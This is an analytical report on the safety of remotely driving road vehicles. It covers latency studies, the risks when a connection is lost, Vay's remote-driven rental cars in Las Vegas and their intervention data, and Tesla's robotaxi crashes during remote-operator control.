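According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), research suggests that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The source is an experiment in *Teleoperation*, by Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019), in which 28 people drove through several scenarios in a simulator with different latencies. At about 300 milliseconds they already drove worse, and they lost confidence in remote driving as the experiment went on. Varying the latency did not consistently worsen their driving.

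That result justifies concern about a delay of 300 milliseconds, but the Senate report goes a little beyond it. The experiment found worse driving in a simulator but did not measure crash rates, and it does not show that shorter delays are safe.

Problems began in much the same range in a test with a mobile robot. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) compared six levels of delay and found the first significant loss of both speed and accuracy between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Small robots are easier to stop than cars, so the result is better evidence about human control than about risk on the road.

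The most relevant experiment on shorter delays is by Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*. They had 29 students drive a simulated city route with pedestrian crossings, traffic lights, overtaking and gaps in traffic to judge. Each student drove with delays of both 50 and 150 milliseconds. The longer delay did not significantly worsen their driving or increase their workload, although they steered and braked slightly more sharply. An experiment this small could easily miss a modest effect, especially on rare events such as crashes. In earlier work on simulated roads between cities, Musicant and two other researchers found more hard steering at 150 milliseconds than at 50, and a clearer increase at 250.

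The students also tried a predictive display, which marks on the screen where the car should be by now. It did not help at a delay of 150 milliseconds, but there is more to correct when delays are longer. Musicant and colleagues describe a simulation by Brudnak in which a 500-millisecond delay cut a vehicle's speed by 30 percent and increased its deviation from the intended path by 148 percent. A predictive display reduced that deviation by 35 percent, which still left it about 60 percent larger than with no delay. Such a display can calculate the car's own movement, but it can't show a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the camera captured the picture.

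Delay makes remote driving less stable even when a program replaces the human driver. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes tests in which a program used delayed video to keep a vehicle in its lane. The program always responds to the same picture in the same way, so any change in performance had to come from the delay. Across 30 runs at each of six delay settings, the vehicle strayed further as the video delay grew. Delaying the steering commands as well made the vehicle more unstable, and more runs ended early. Performance fell faster than the delay rose, because the program was correcting errors that had already changed and then had to correct its own corrections.

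Most of these experiments used volunteers, often students. Professional remote drivers may cope better, since Beech and colleagues' participants improved from week to week. On the other hand, simulated traffic doesn't frighten drivers, and a simulated crash has no consequences for them.

### The operators' figures

Senator Markey's office asked seven US operators for their latency and published the following one-way figures.

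| Operator | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | not published |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | not published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not published |
| Zoox | not published | 333 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the office, 80 ms back | not published |
| Aurora and Tesla | none given | none given |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 300 milliseconds in Neumeier and colleagues' experiment, although most are lower. Musicant and colleagues explain that simulators can apply the whole delay in one direction, because the driver notices only how long the car takes to respond. A simulator's 300 milliseconds then corresponds to the round trip. If the delay is the same both ways, Waymo's round trip is 300 milliseconds for staff in the US and 500 for staff abroad, and Nuro's is 400. Motional's is 380.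 By this comparison, several operators' delays are at or above the level at which people in the simulator drove worse.

The total delay may be even longer. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo defines latency as the time needed to transmit a piece of information, and doesn't mention the camera or the screen, which caused most of the delay in Modena.

Delay matters much less for staff who only give advice. Waymo's agents take seconds to answer a request, so an extra 100 milliseconds each way for staff in the Philippines hardly changes the total response time. Senator Markey's office sees serious risks in the wide range of latency figures, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

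Latency matters most at Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive, but Tesla gave no latency figure. At its 10 mph limit for remote driving, even a half-second round-trip delay would add only 2.2 meters to the stopping distance.

Average latency is not enough to judge whether remote driving is safe. At May Mobility's worst-case latency of 500 milliseconds, a car going 30 mph travels 6.7 meters during the delay, compared with less than 2 meters at the company's typical latency. That is not a serious problem for a vehicle that drives itself and is waiting for advice, but a remote driver at that speed would always have to allow for the longer distance.

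### When the link drops

If the connection fails, a car that can drive itself loses remote advice but can still drive. Waymo says its cars can continue until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Zoox says its vehicles can pull over without a connection. Motional's cars make a controlled stop or stay where they are if that is safe. These are the companies' own descriptions, and pulling over or stopping safely may be harder than usual in the unusual places where cars need remote help.

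A remotely driven car with no automated driving system (ADS) has worse options if it loses its connection. It has to stop, because nobody is steering. Braking hard stops it in the shortest distance but may surprise the driver behind. Braking gently gives that driver more time, but the car travels further with nobody watching the road ahead.

Brettin and colleagues simulated how a lost connection affects the vehicle behind a remotely driven car. They took about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another from drone recordings of traffic on a straight city street in Germany with a speed limit of 50 km/h. In each, they assumed that the vehicle in front was remotely driven, lost its link and immediately braked to a standstill, and that the driver behind braked after a fixed reaction time. The ranges below come from two models of how that driver brakes.

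| Reaction time of the driver behind | Share of collisions, firm braking in front (3.4 m/s²) | Share of collisions, braking half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1% | less than 0.1% |
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These high rates are not crash frequencies. Many of the 186,000 moments are successive frames of the same two vehicles, so there were far fewer independent cases. The researchers selected only vehicles that were following another, gave every driver the same reaction time, and assumed no swerving or automatic emergency braking. They also chose a braking rate between normal and emergency braking. Drivers in ordinary traffic sometimes brake that hard, and fewer than half of the cars behind hit them.

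Brettin and colleagues reasonably reply that drivers usually expect braking because they can see a reason for it, such as a red light or a pedestrian, whereas nobody behind a remotely driven car can see that its link has failed. They are also right that these collisions would be additional, since a driver on board would rarely brake like that for no visible reason. The simulation is good evidence that immediate braking can cause crashes, though only weak evidence of how often it would.

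How often a lost connection leads to a rear-end crash depends largely on how often the link fails. If it fails once every 1,000 miles, another vehicle is close behind in one failure out of 10, and 1 in 10 of those vehicles hits the car, there would be 10 rear-end crashes per million miles. Many would be minor, but the human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have only 3.77 injury crashes of all kinds over the same distance. Reducing the rear-end crash rate to 0.1 per million miles would require a link that fails only once every 100,000 miles. An operator cannot promise that on its own, because it doesn't control the phone masts or how many other people are using them.

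Speed matters even more when the connection is lost than it does for delay. A car braking at 3.4 meters per second squared stops in 3 meters and 1.3 seconds from 10 mph, in 26 meters and almost 4 seconds from 30 mph, and in 124 meters and 8.5 seconds from 65 mph. No one is steering during that time, so on a curve, a car that kept going straight would leave its lane.

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have proposed a partial remedy, the free corridor. The remote driver's screen shows the path that the car would take if the link failed, and the driver keeps that path clear. This protects people ahead of the car unless someone steps into the corridor after the link fails, but it does little for the vehicle behind. If the corridor is short, the car has to brake almost as hard as it can to stay inside it. If it is long, the driver may be unable to keep it clear on a street with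 parked cars, or may have to go very slowly.

Ordinary driver assistance can't take over when the link fails either. Automatic emergency braking reacts to an imminent collision but does not steer the car to a safe place. Lane keeping and adaptive cruise control require supervision, which no one can provide once the link is lost.

### Stopping safely without the remote driver

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, point out a weakness in using remote drivers to recover stuck automated vehicles. If the link fails halfway through a construction site, the only backup is the software that needed a remote driver because it wasn't designed for that site.

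One proposal would allow a remote person to guide or drive a vehicle only where the vehicle could reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If the link failed, a separate onboard system built for that one task would take over. Operators now choose their areas mainly by network coverage. With the onboard system, safety would no longer depend on a connection that nobody can guarantee, though coverage would still determine whether the service was practical.

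The researchers give the example of a vehicle on a highway with an 80 km/h speed limit. The automated driving system (ADS) can drive there in dry weather but not in rain. A remote driver may take over in the rain, provided that the onboard system can still stop the vehicle safely on a wet road. Neither the ADS nor the remote driver may drive in snow, because the vehicle could not reach a safe stop if something went wrong. The researchers allow for possible exceptions in emergencies, such as rescuing people from a natural disaster.

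BSI Flex 1886, a British guide to remote operation, similarly requires vehicles to have enough self-driving ability to stop safely when the link fails. It calls stopping in a straight line "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

The researchers acknowledge that the proposal has a drawback. In their view, a system that can bring a vehicle to a safe stop with nobody to take over is a Level 4 system, meaning one that drives without human backup within a limited domain. Remote driving was supposed to make up for the lack of such a system. They have not built or tested one, and it might be as difficult to develop as the automation it was meant to support.

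Still, stopping safely is easier than finishing the trip. The onboard system has to detect what is around the vehicle, pick a place to stop and get there, without having to interpret a police officer's gestures or find its way out of a construction site.

The difficulty of stopping safely after a lost connection depends on speed. At 10 mph on an empty lane, braking in a straight line for 3 meters may be good enough. At 30 mph in city traffic, the system has to stay in its lane for several seconds and account for the vehicle behind. At 65 mph, it may have to cross a lane of traffic to reach the shoulder, which requires much of what an automated driving system (ADS) does. A company without an ADS can lower the risk by driving slowly or choosing quiet streets, but it still depends on the connection. One of the proposal's four authors works for Vay, which has to solve this problem for rental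 cars that cannot drive themselves.

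## Vay: remote drivers on ordinary streets

Vay's rental cars have no automated driving system (ADS). A remote driver steers and brakes them all the way to the customer at normal city speeds, so the service tests whether a person can drive as safely from an office as from the driver's seat. Vay has published only part of the data needed to judge this.

### The service in Las Vegas

Customers order a car through an app, and a remote driver takes over again when they finish with it. The remote drivers work in a downtown office. Each has a steering wheel, pedals and three screens, and hears the street through headphones. A blue line on the screen shows the car's path, with an extra meter marked on each side for hazards such as an opening door on a parked car.

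Vay first drove a car with nobody in it on a European public road in February 2023, according to Vay (2023). The European Investment Bank (EIB) reports that Hamburg authorized this at a time when Germany had no national ordinance on remote driving. The Las Vegas service followed in January 2024. Public sources do not make clear what permission, if any, Nevada requires for it. The cars were still on the road in September 2026, when Herger (2026) posted footage of one in *Waymo, Vay, and Zoox in Las Vegas*.

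In April 2026, Vay (2026) announced that it had 175 cars in Las Vegas and had passed 60,000 rides. Its service area includes the Strip, Chinatown and the northeast. These figures come only from the company, although local media such as Vegas Inc repeat them. Vay does not appear to have published how far its remote drivers have driven or how many crashes they have had.

Even a record with no injury crashes would prove little so far. If each ride requires 5 miles of remote driving, Vay's remote drivers would have covered 300,000 miles by April 2026. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.1 over that distance. Drivers who match the benchmark would have no injury crashes about one time in three, and drivers with twice that crash rate would have none about one time in ten. To show with 95 percent confidence that its remote drivers are no worse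 than the benchmark, Vay would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. The comparison would also slightly favor Vay, because its cars usually have nobody inside to injure while a remote driver is at the controls.

One near miss has been reported publicly. According to a FOX5 television report retold in Hoodline's *Vegas Cabbie* (2026), a Vay car crossed in front of a taxi that had a green light near the Sphere, an entertainment venue. The taxi driver, who had two passengers, braked just in time. Vay told the station that an internal review had found human error rather than a technical failure, but gave no details.

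A single incident can't establish a rate, but this one shows the limits of the safety case made by Vay's chief executive, Thomas von der Ohe. He says in X107.5's *Vay Grows Remote-Driving Rental Fleet to 175 Cars in Las Vegas* (2026) that Vay's remote drivers cannot speed and that the company has no drunk driving, but a sober driver within the speed limit can still run a red light.

### When the safety driver took over

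The most detailed data on Vay's drivers come from *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), by Ole Hans, who works in Vay's operational safety department, and Jürgen Adamy of the Technical University of Darmstadt. The paper examines occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car took over because the remote driver had made a mistake. It covers 25 remote drivers and 14,292 km (8,880 miles) of driving between August 2023 and December 2024. The drivers had completed Vay's standard course but were still gaining experience with a safety driver on board. They drove only in daylight, without rain, snow or ice, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph.

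Safety drivers intervened 183 times, or once every 78 km. This count excludes technical failures and cases in which another road user was at fault, so the total number of takeovers was higher. The distances in the table are calculated from the shares the researchers report.

| Reason for the intervention | Cases | Drivers with under 200 km of experience | Drivers with 200–800 km of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
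| Failed to respond in time to other road users or obstacles | 69 | one every 84 km | one every 508 km |
| Was about to leave the lane | 41 | one every 122 km | one every 1,451 km |
| Braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light | 35 | one every 153 km | one every 1,270 km |
| Misjudged a light that was turning red | 14 | not given | not given |
| Other | 24 | not given | not given |

Beginners who braked too late had usually noticed the sign or light. In 25 of their 27 cases, they had called it out loud but then didn't brake firmly or early enough. When a light changed, the common mistake was a bad decision, either to try to get across or to brake too hard. Nine of these 14 cases happened at 19 mph or more.

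Many of the other mistakes happened at very low speed. About 61 percent of the failures to respond to other road users occurred below 6 mph, mostly at intersections and junctions. When drivers drifted out of their lane, they usually drifted to the left, often while turning slowly. Cars move slowly at intersections, where drivers have to make the hard decisions, so this doesn't mean that driving slowly causes mistakes. Still, a low speed limit will do more to reduce the harm from a remote driver's mistakes than to prevent them.

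Remote drivers improved quickly over their first 400 km, then leveled off. For the three most common kinds of mistake combined, safety drivers intervened once every 38 km with beginners and once every 290 km with drivers who had more than 200 km of experience. Average speed also rose, from 19 km/h for beginners to 24 km/h after 500 km of experience, so the more experienced drivers were not simply more cautious.

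Some of the improvement may have come from weaker drivers leaving early, which would have improved the average even if nobody had learned anything. If all 25 drivers had reached 800 km, they would have covered 20,000 km, but the data include only 14,292 km. The researchers excluded some trips, but some drivers may also have left or not yet reached 800 km.

### How serious the mistakes were

A companion paper, *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025), grades the same 183 interventions by what might have happened without the safety driver. It helps to separate clumsy driving from dangerous driving, though it is not independent confirmation. The paper places 104 cases in a class where other road users would have had to react, though not in an emergency, or where the driver would have committed a minor offense, such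 as failing to stop at a stop sign. Another 22 are in a class that includes running a red light or forcing someone else into an emergency maneuver. The two most serious cases carried a significant chance of damage to the car, minor in one and substantial in the other, with slight or moderate injuries at worst.

These grades depend on judgment, because safety drivers step in as a precaution. Hans and Adamy acknowledge that they cannot tell whether each mistake would have led to danger. The rate they measured equals about 20,600 interventions per million miles. For remote drivers to match Waymo's human benchmark without a safety driver, no more than about 1 in 5,500 of those mistakes could end in an injury crash. The share could be that low, since most of the mistakes were minor and beginners made most of them. But 183 cases are far too few to distinguish a risk of 1 in 5,500 from 1 in 500,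 a risk that would make remote drivers 11 times as dangerous as the benchmark.

In the companion paper, Hans and Adamy also used the cars' motion data to look for harsh driving. This analysis covers 20 drivers and 2,644 km, including trips with nobody in the car. They counted 558 cases of hard braking, 979 of hard acceleration and 142 of sharp steering. These add up to 1,679, although the paper gives the total as 1,646. Hard braking, which they define as slowing at more than 2.5 meters per second squared, happened about once every 5 km.

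When drivers braked late for a stop sign or red light, they nearly always braked hard to a standstill. That is a risk for the vehicle behind, though they may have braked less sharply than the cars in the simulation of lost connections. Drivers with more than 500 km of experience did this less often, but they accelerated hard more often than beginners. The researchers attribute this to better control and more confidence. The experienced drivers may also have learned to take smaller gaps in traffic. About 11 percent of the hard accelerations happened during turns where no signal held back other traffic and the driver had to pick a gap.

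The researchers did not have the same people drive the same streets from inside the car for comparison. People new to a driving job make mistakes in ordinary cars too, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how many of the mistakes were due to remote driving.

### Judging speed and distance from a screen

When Hans and Adamy asked 19 Vay drivers what they found difficult, 11 named braking. One said it was hard to work out how firmly to press the pedal without stopping too sharply. Someone in a car feels the deceleration and adjusts the pedal without thinking, but a remote driver has to judge it by eye. Because the video is delayed, the car has travelled a little further by the time the driver can see that it is not slowing enough.

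Distance is also hard to judge from pictures. A driver in the car can move their head and see near objects shift against those behind them, but a camera mounted on the car gives the same view however the remote driver moves. A wide-angle lens shows more of the street but distorts its proportions, while a narrow lens shows less of what is coming from the side. A limited view can also mislead people about where they are heading. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned the robot's camera to the left, forgot to turn it back, and drove the robot into the crowd. Vay uses separate screens for the front and both sides, which makes that mistake less likely.

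Experienced remote drivers describe the same problems. *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, a University of Oxford study by Hardin, Salvini and colleagues, draws on questionnaires from 16 remote drivers at five companies and interviews with four. Drivers reported that distance looked different on screen and that speed was hard to estimate without feeling the car move. They found T-junctions difficult because they could not shift their viewpoint to see more. But some said that in certain situations they could see around the vehicle better than from the driver's seat.

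These limits may therefore explain why beginners at Vay braked late and left their lanes in slow turns. Hans and Adamy name latency, the missing sense of motion and distorted space as possible causes, but they did not test them separately.

The drivers Hardin and colleagues interviewed rejected the worry that remote drivers, who cannot be hurt in a crash, might feel detached from the danger and treat the job like a video game. "We don't have that sensation. Ever," one said. Of those who filled in the questionnaire, 69 percent found remote driving more stressful than sitting in the car as a safety driver, and none found it less stressful. Some feared that an accident could damage the whole industry.

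People this worried are probably not treating the road as a game. But they were describing their own employers' business, and some were reluctant to take part in a study that might make it look bad. Their answers suggest that fatigue is a more likely problem than indifference. Drivers reported headaches and eye strain after long or stressful sessions, and one was physically exhausted after six or seven hours of remote driving, even with breaks. Most never drove for more than two hours at a time.

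### Driving the whole trip or taking over halfway

Situation awareness takes time to build. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels, noticing, understanding and predicting, each of which depends on the one before. A Vay driver can work through them gradually, because the trip starts with a parked car and the driver can look around before pulling out. By the first difficult junction, they have been watching the traffic for some time and know how the car responds. Even so, drivers told Hardin and colleagues that it took them between a few minutes and an hour to feel immersed in a drive.

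Someone who takes over a stuck automated vehicle has to start at the first level, perhaps in the middle of a junction. Lu and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of traffic on a three-lane road and found that viewers needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the positions of the other cars, and 20 seconds or more to judge their speeds. In field trials with semi-autonomous vehicles, Scholtz and colleagues (2004) found that remote operators needed about 29 seconds to grasp the situation if they knew that the vehicle's planned route had failed, and 162 seconds on average if they had to find out for themselves what was wrong. These were off-road vehicles with early interfaces, so the exact times may not carry over to a modern robotaxi, but the difference between the two cases probably does, because a robotaxi's software often cannot identify its own mistake.

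Vay's record on rental deliveries is therefore a poor guide to how well remote drivers could rescue robotaxis. Its delivery drivers know the scene better when a problem arises, but they also drive every mile, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. Vay's remote drivers also help driverless trucks from Kodiak Robotics in Texas through complicated low-speed stretches, such as a customer's yard, before the software takes over again, according to X107.5. These drivers have to make sense of a place partway through a trip, in a vehicle that handles very differently from a small Kia. Drivers in the Oxford study considered local knowledge of the streets essential, and a remote driver who serves trucks across a large area will often lack it.

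### How far training helps

The Las Vegas results are good evidence that practice helps drivers handle the car. After 200 km, drivers no longer completely failed to react to a sign or light, and they left their lane far less often. They also developed tricks to make up for what they could not feel. Some lift off the accelerator a few meters before it seems necessary, and one lines up an on-screen box with the painted stop line.

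Much of this practice can take place with a safety driver on board. According to Vay's *How we make remote driving possible*, its remote drivers first qualify as safety drivers, so they learn to supervise a car from inside before they drive one remotely. Vay's *How we train our Remote Drivers for safety* lists a clean license and two years of professional driving experience among the entry requirements. That is stricter than the two years of ordinary driving that Hans and Adamy report for the people in their studies, so newer recruits may make fewer mistakes.

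The time drivers need to become competent is less certain. Hardin and colleagues heard estimates ranging from one or two drives to a couple of months for getting used to the delay. One driver put it at about 500 km, which is close to where the improvement in Las Vegas leveled off. Another said it took up to six months for the brain to be "fully re-programmed". The researchers found no standard training for the job, and companies did not share their methods.

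Safety depends most on how often drivers still make serious mistakes once they have stopped improving. The intervention data end at 800 km of experience, and every trip in them had a safety driver on board. Nobody outside Vay knows how often its experienced drivers make a mistake when there is no one in the car to correct it. Staff turnover also matters, because each new remote driver has to get through the error-prone first 200 km. Vay plans to expand its Las Vegas team into the hundreds, which will add more new drivers.

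Training also can't help a driver see what the cameras miss, so Vay is adding software. Nexar (2026), a maker of driving cameras and AI safety systems, announced in March that Vay would build Nexar's crash-prediction model into its remote driving platform, starting with Vay's engineering cars. Timely warnings could help with the most common mistake in Hans and Adamy's data, responding late to other road users. False alarms would be a drawback because remote drivers already have to take in almost everything by sight.

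### One human driver in place of another

Without remote driving, an employee would have to deliver the car in person, or the customer would have to walk to it or travel some other way. If an employee would otherwise drive the car, the safety effect depends on whether remote drivers crash more or less often than drivers inside the car.

Vay's remote drivers could turn out to be safer or less safe than drivers in the car. In the IIHS analysis of crashes, incapacitated drivers accounted for 10 percent and perception errors for 23 percent. Even if Vay prevented all the incapacitation crashes through supervision and scheduled breaks, its drivers might see less well than they would from the car, and a rise of about 43 percent in perception-error crashes would cancel the benefit. Vay's speed controls should prevent some other crashes, so perception-error crashes could rise somewhat further before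 the benefit was lost. However, the calculation assumes that the person who would otherwise drive is as likely to be drunk or asleep as the average motorist, which overstates the risk for a professional delivery driver.

If the customer would otherwise have driven their own car, the delivery adds miles, so even remote drivers as safe as ordinary motorists would add crashes. The delivery may not add miles when it replaces a taxi ride, because taxis also drive empty between fares.

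Vay is well placed to find out how its remote drivers compare with drivers inside the car, because its customers drive the same cars in the same city, minutes after a remote driver has delivered them. The company could compare hard braking, near misses and crashes per mile between the two groups on the same streets at the same times of day. Its customers include tourists and people who have never driven an electric car, so a fair comparison would also need some trips with Vay's own professionals driving from inside the car.

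Results of that kind can't show that remote driving improves on an ADS, because Vay's cars don't have one. Remote driving can now also be compared with an ADS in Las Vegas, where Waymo started a driverless taxi service in September 2026, joining Amazon's Zoox (Zoltek, 2026, *Waymo launches driverless taxi service in Las Vegas*). If Vay's remote drivers were exactly as safe as the motorists in Waymo's benchmark, they would have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars. That would be a strong reason not to have them take over from an ADS that is working well, but a much weaker reason not to have them move a stuck car a short distance at walking pace.

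## Tesla: remote driving below 10 mph

Tesla's remote staff may drive a robotaxi only when it is stuck, and never faster than 10 mph. They have crashed five cars this way since the service began in Austin in June 2025. All five crashes happened at low speed, and only one caused an injury, which was minor. But Tesla has not published how often its staff take over, so outsiders cannot calculate how often remote driving ends in a crash.

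### When an operator may drive

According to Tesla's letter to Senator Markey of March 26, 2026, operators may take direct control of a car only after all milder measures have failed. When a car or a rider requests help, internal software assigns the request to an operator in Austin, Texas, or Palo Alto, California. The operator can first advise the car, change its path or destination, restart its systems, or nudge it forward or backward.

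An operator can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the automated driving system (ADS) grants access, though another passage in the letter allows direct control to begin only from a standstill. The car then enforces the 10 mph limit. The system also limits acceleration, and it checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts any command. Tesla gives these limits as examples and does not list a check that the path is clear.

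Tesla says it allows remote driving to "promptly move a vehicle that may be in a compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a field worker. That is a good reason if the car is blocking a fire station or standing in a fast lane. But the rule, as Tesla describes it, allows remote driving when other measures have failed, whether or not the car is in anyone's way. An operator could follow the rule and still drive a car that would have been safe where it was.

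Tesla did not answer Senator Markey's questions about how often operators get involved, the delay on the link, and which crashes remote staff had contributed to. It wrote that some of the answers would reveal trade secrets. By then, two crashes had already happened during remote driving.

### Two crashes with a safety monitor on board

The public learned about those two crashes in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting the descriptions in its crash reports to NHTSA. Both happened in Austin. Neither car had passengers, but each had a safety monitor, an employee who rides along to oversee the software.

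In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi stopped at the side of a street and would not go forward, so the safety monitor asked for help. According to Tesla's description, quoted in TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, the remote operator took control, gradually sped up, turned toward the left side of the street, and drove over the curb into a metal fence. The car was going 8 mph. According to WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*, Tesla reported that the safety monitor had minor injuries and was not hospitalized. Some news stories leave out the injury, but the federal data listed in *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* include it.

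The other crash happened in January 2026. According to NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), the car was driving straight along a street when the safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator took over once the car had stopped, continued straight, and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. The crash scraped the front left fender and tire but injured nobody.

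It is unclear how much the safety monitors could have done to prevent the crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts them behind the wheel in both crashes, while WIRED puts them in the passenger seat. The federal report on the January crash states only that a monitor was present. If the monitors were behind the wheel, they had a brake pedal within reach and did not use it in time, but if they were in the passenger seat, they had no pedals. In either seat, they had little time to react, since a gently accelerating car reaches 8 mph in about four seconds. They had also just asked someone else to deal with the problem, which may have made them slower to suspect that the operator was making a mistake.

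The monitors' presence also weakens the case for remote driving in these two crashes. Tesla justifies remote driving as a way to avoid waiting for someone to reach the car, but an employee was already there. The cars were Model Ys, which have a steering wheel and pedals, so the monitor could have driven past the obstacle, after changing seats if necessary. Tesla may have wanted to practice remote recovery before running cars without monitors. It began removing them on January 22, 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article based on NHTSA's crash data. A closed course would have been a safer place to practice.

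### Three slower crashes

The next crash was in Houston in May 2026, about a month after Tesla started service there. NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026) describes a car that had stopped on a dead-end residential road. While an operator was helping it get out, the car went onto a grassy slope. The operator kept trying to recover the car and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. The car had no passenger, and Tesla reported only property damage.

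*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes two more crashes in August. In Dallas, a car had stopped on a residential street between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV. An operator took control, drove it forward and touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In an Austin alley, an operator trying to pass between a dumpster and a utility pole hit the dumpster at about 1 mph. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

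Latency probably doesn't explain the Dallas crash. At 0.4 mph a car moves about 18 centimeters a second, so a delay of 0.3 seconds accounts for only 5 centimeters. The operator more likely misjudged the space beside the car, since remote drivers at other companies find distances hard to judge on a screen. Noah Goodall, an independent researcher on self-driving vehicles, told WIRED that the two earlier Austin crashes raised questions about latency and about how much the operator could see and how sharply.

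Better cameras might not have revealed the stump in Houston. A driver in the car could have missed it too, but could have got out to look before driving across the grass. A remote driver cannot do that, and this matters most in the cramped or unusual places where cars get stuck.

### Was the alternative safer?

In hindsight, any choice that ends in a crash looks worse than waiting, so a fair comparison has to use what the operator could have expected beforehand.

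In Houston, waiting would almost certainly have been safer. The car was empty and at the end of a residential street, where it was in very few people's way. In Dallas, the car may have been blocking the street, but the mixer truck would have left eventually. For the alley in Austin, Motorhead notes that Tesla's description gives no reason for the takeover, so we can't compare it with waiting. In the crashes with a safety monitor, the best alternative was probably to let the monitor drive. None of the published details mention fast traffic approaching or an ambulance trying to get past.

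So the known crashes provide little support for Tesla's reason for having remote drivers, but they are not a fair sample of what those drivers do. If a remote driver moved a car out of the path of a fire engine without hitting anything, there would be no crash report.

Tesla's software also makes mistakes at low speed, so it might not have done better than the remote operators if it had kept driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes a car in Dallas that turned into a parking lot at 5 mph and hit a metal chain across the entrance, eight months after another Tesla did much the same in Austin. Another report to NHTSA describes a car that struck a curb while reversing into an empty space. But in at least four of the five remote-driving crashes, the car had already stopped before the operator took control, so the realistic alternative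 was to leave it where it was.

That alternative may become less attractive. Around September 2026, Tesla began public rides in the Cybercab, whose driverless version has no steering wheel or pedals. A field worker can't simply get in and drive it away, so the wait for help could be longer, or the car could need a tow truck.

### Three of 22 is not a crash rate

By July 2026, three of Tesla's 22 robotaxi crash reports involved remote driving. The database contains only crashes, so it omits any case where a remote operator freed a car without a collision. Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in those reports ended in a collision would therefore be true however safe remote driving was.

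As of July, a remote operator was driving in three of the 22 reported crashes, or about 14 percent. This figure doesn't measure how often remote drives end in a crash, and it can fall even if remote driving stays equally dangerous. By November, remote drivers had crashed two more cars, but their share had fallen to 12 percent (five of 43) because the number of other crashes had grown faster.

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of sessions, or times an operator took direct control. Electrek pointed out in July that Tesla does not disclose how often operators intervene, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reported the same in October. The table shows how much the crash rate depends on the number of sessions. Five crashes are too few to give a precise rate even if that number is known, so the last column allows for chance.

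| Assumed number of sessions | Risk per session with 3 crashes | Risk per session with 5 crashes | 95 percent range for 5 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 9 to 1 in 61 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 86 to 1 in 620 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 860 to 1 in 6,200 |

If Tesla's remote-driving collisions occurred over only 100 sessions, the practice would be reckless. Many people would accept the same number over 10,000 sessions, risking a scraped fender to clear a blocked road.

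Mileage does not narrow this down much. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* gives Tesla's own figure of 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. Over that distance, 1,000 sessions would average one every 3,110 miles and 10,000 would average one every 311 miles, and Tesla could reasonably call either rate rare. The figure excludes miles with a safety monitor on board, so it does not cover the fence crash.

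Crashes per mile of remote driving wouldn't be a useful measure either, because ordinary drivers spend most of their miles on open road, while these operators spend theirs squeezing past trucks and dumpsters. If each session covered 50 meters, the operators would have crashed once every 62 miles even with 10,000 sessions, far more often than any ordinary driver. It would be fairer to compare them with people parking in tight spaces.

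The number of crashes is uncertain too. Companies have to report only certain kinds of crash, so some light contacts may be missing. According to Motorhead, Tesla filed all five crashes with its ADS "verified engaged", and in two of them it did not mark a remote operator in the field for the driver. A researcher who relied on that field in July would have found one remote-driving crash instead of three.

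Tesla's public statements have not clarified the record. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, blamed the reported incidents in those miles on others hitting stationary Teslas. That explanation does not fit the Houston crash, which may not have been "notable" but happened when Tesla's own operator drove into a stump.

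Tesla could settle much of this by publishing its data. It logs all remote actions, so it already has the number of sessions. It would also be useful to disclose where each car was stuck, since a crash risk worth taking in one place may not be worth taking in another.

### When the risk is worth taking

Part of the answer doesn't depend on the missing number. Suppose being hit from behind at speed is 50 times as bad as a typical scrape under remote driving. If 1 in 200 remote-driving sessions ends in a scrape, remote driving is safer than waiting wherever more than 1 in 10,000 waits would end in a rear-end collision at speed. If only 1 in 2,000 sessions does, the threshold falls to 1 in 100,000 waits.

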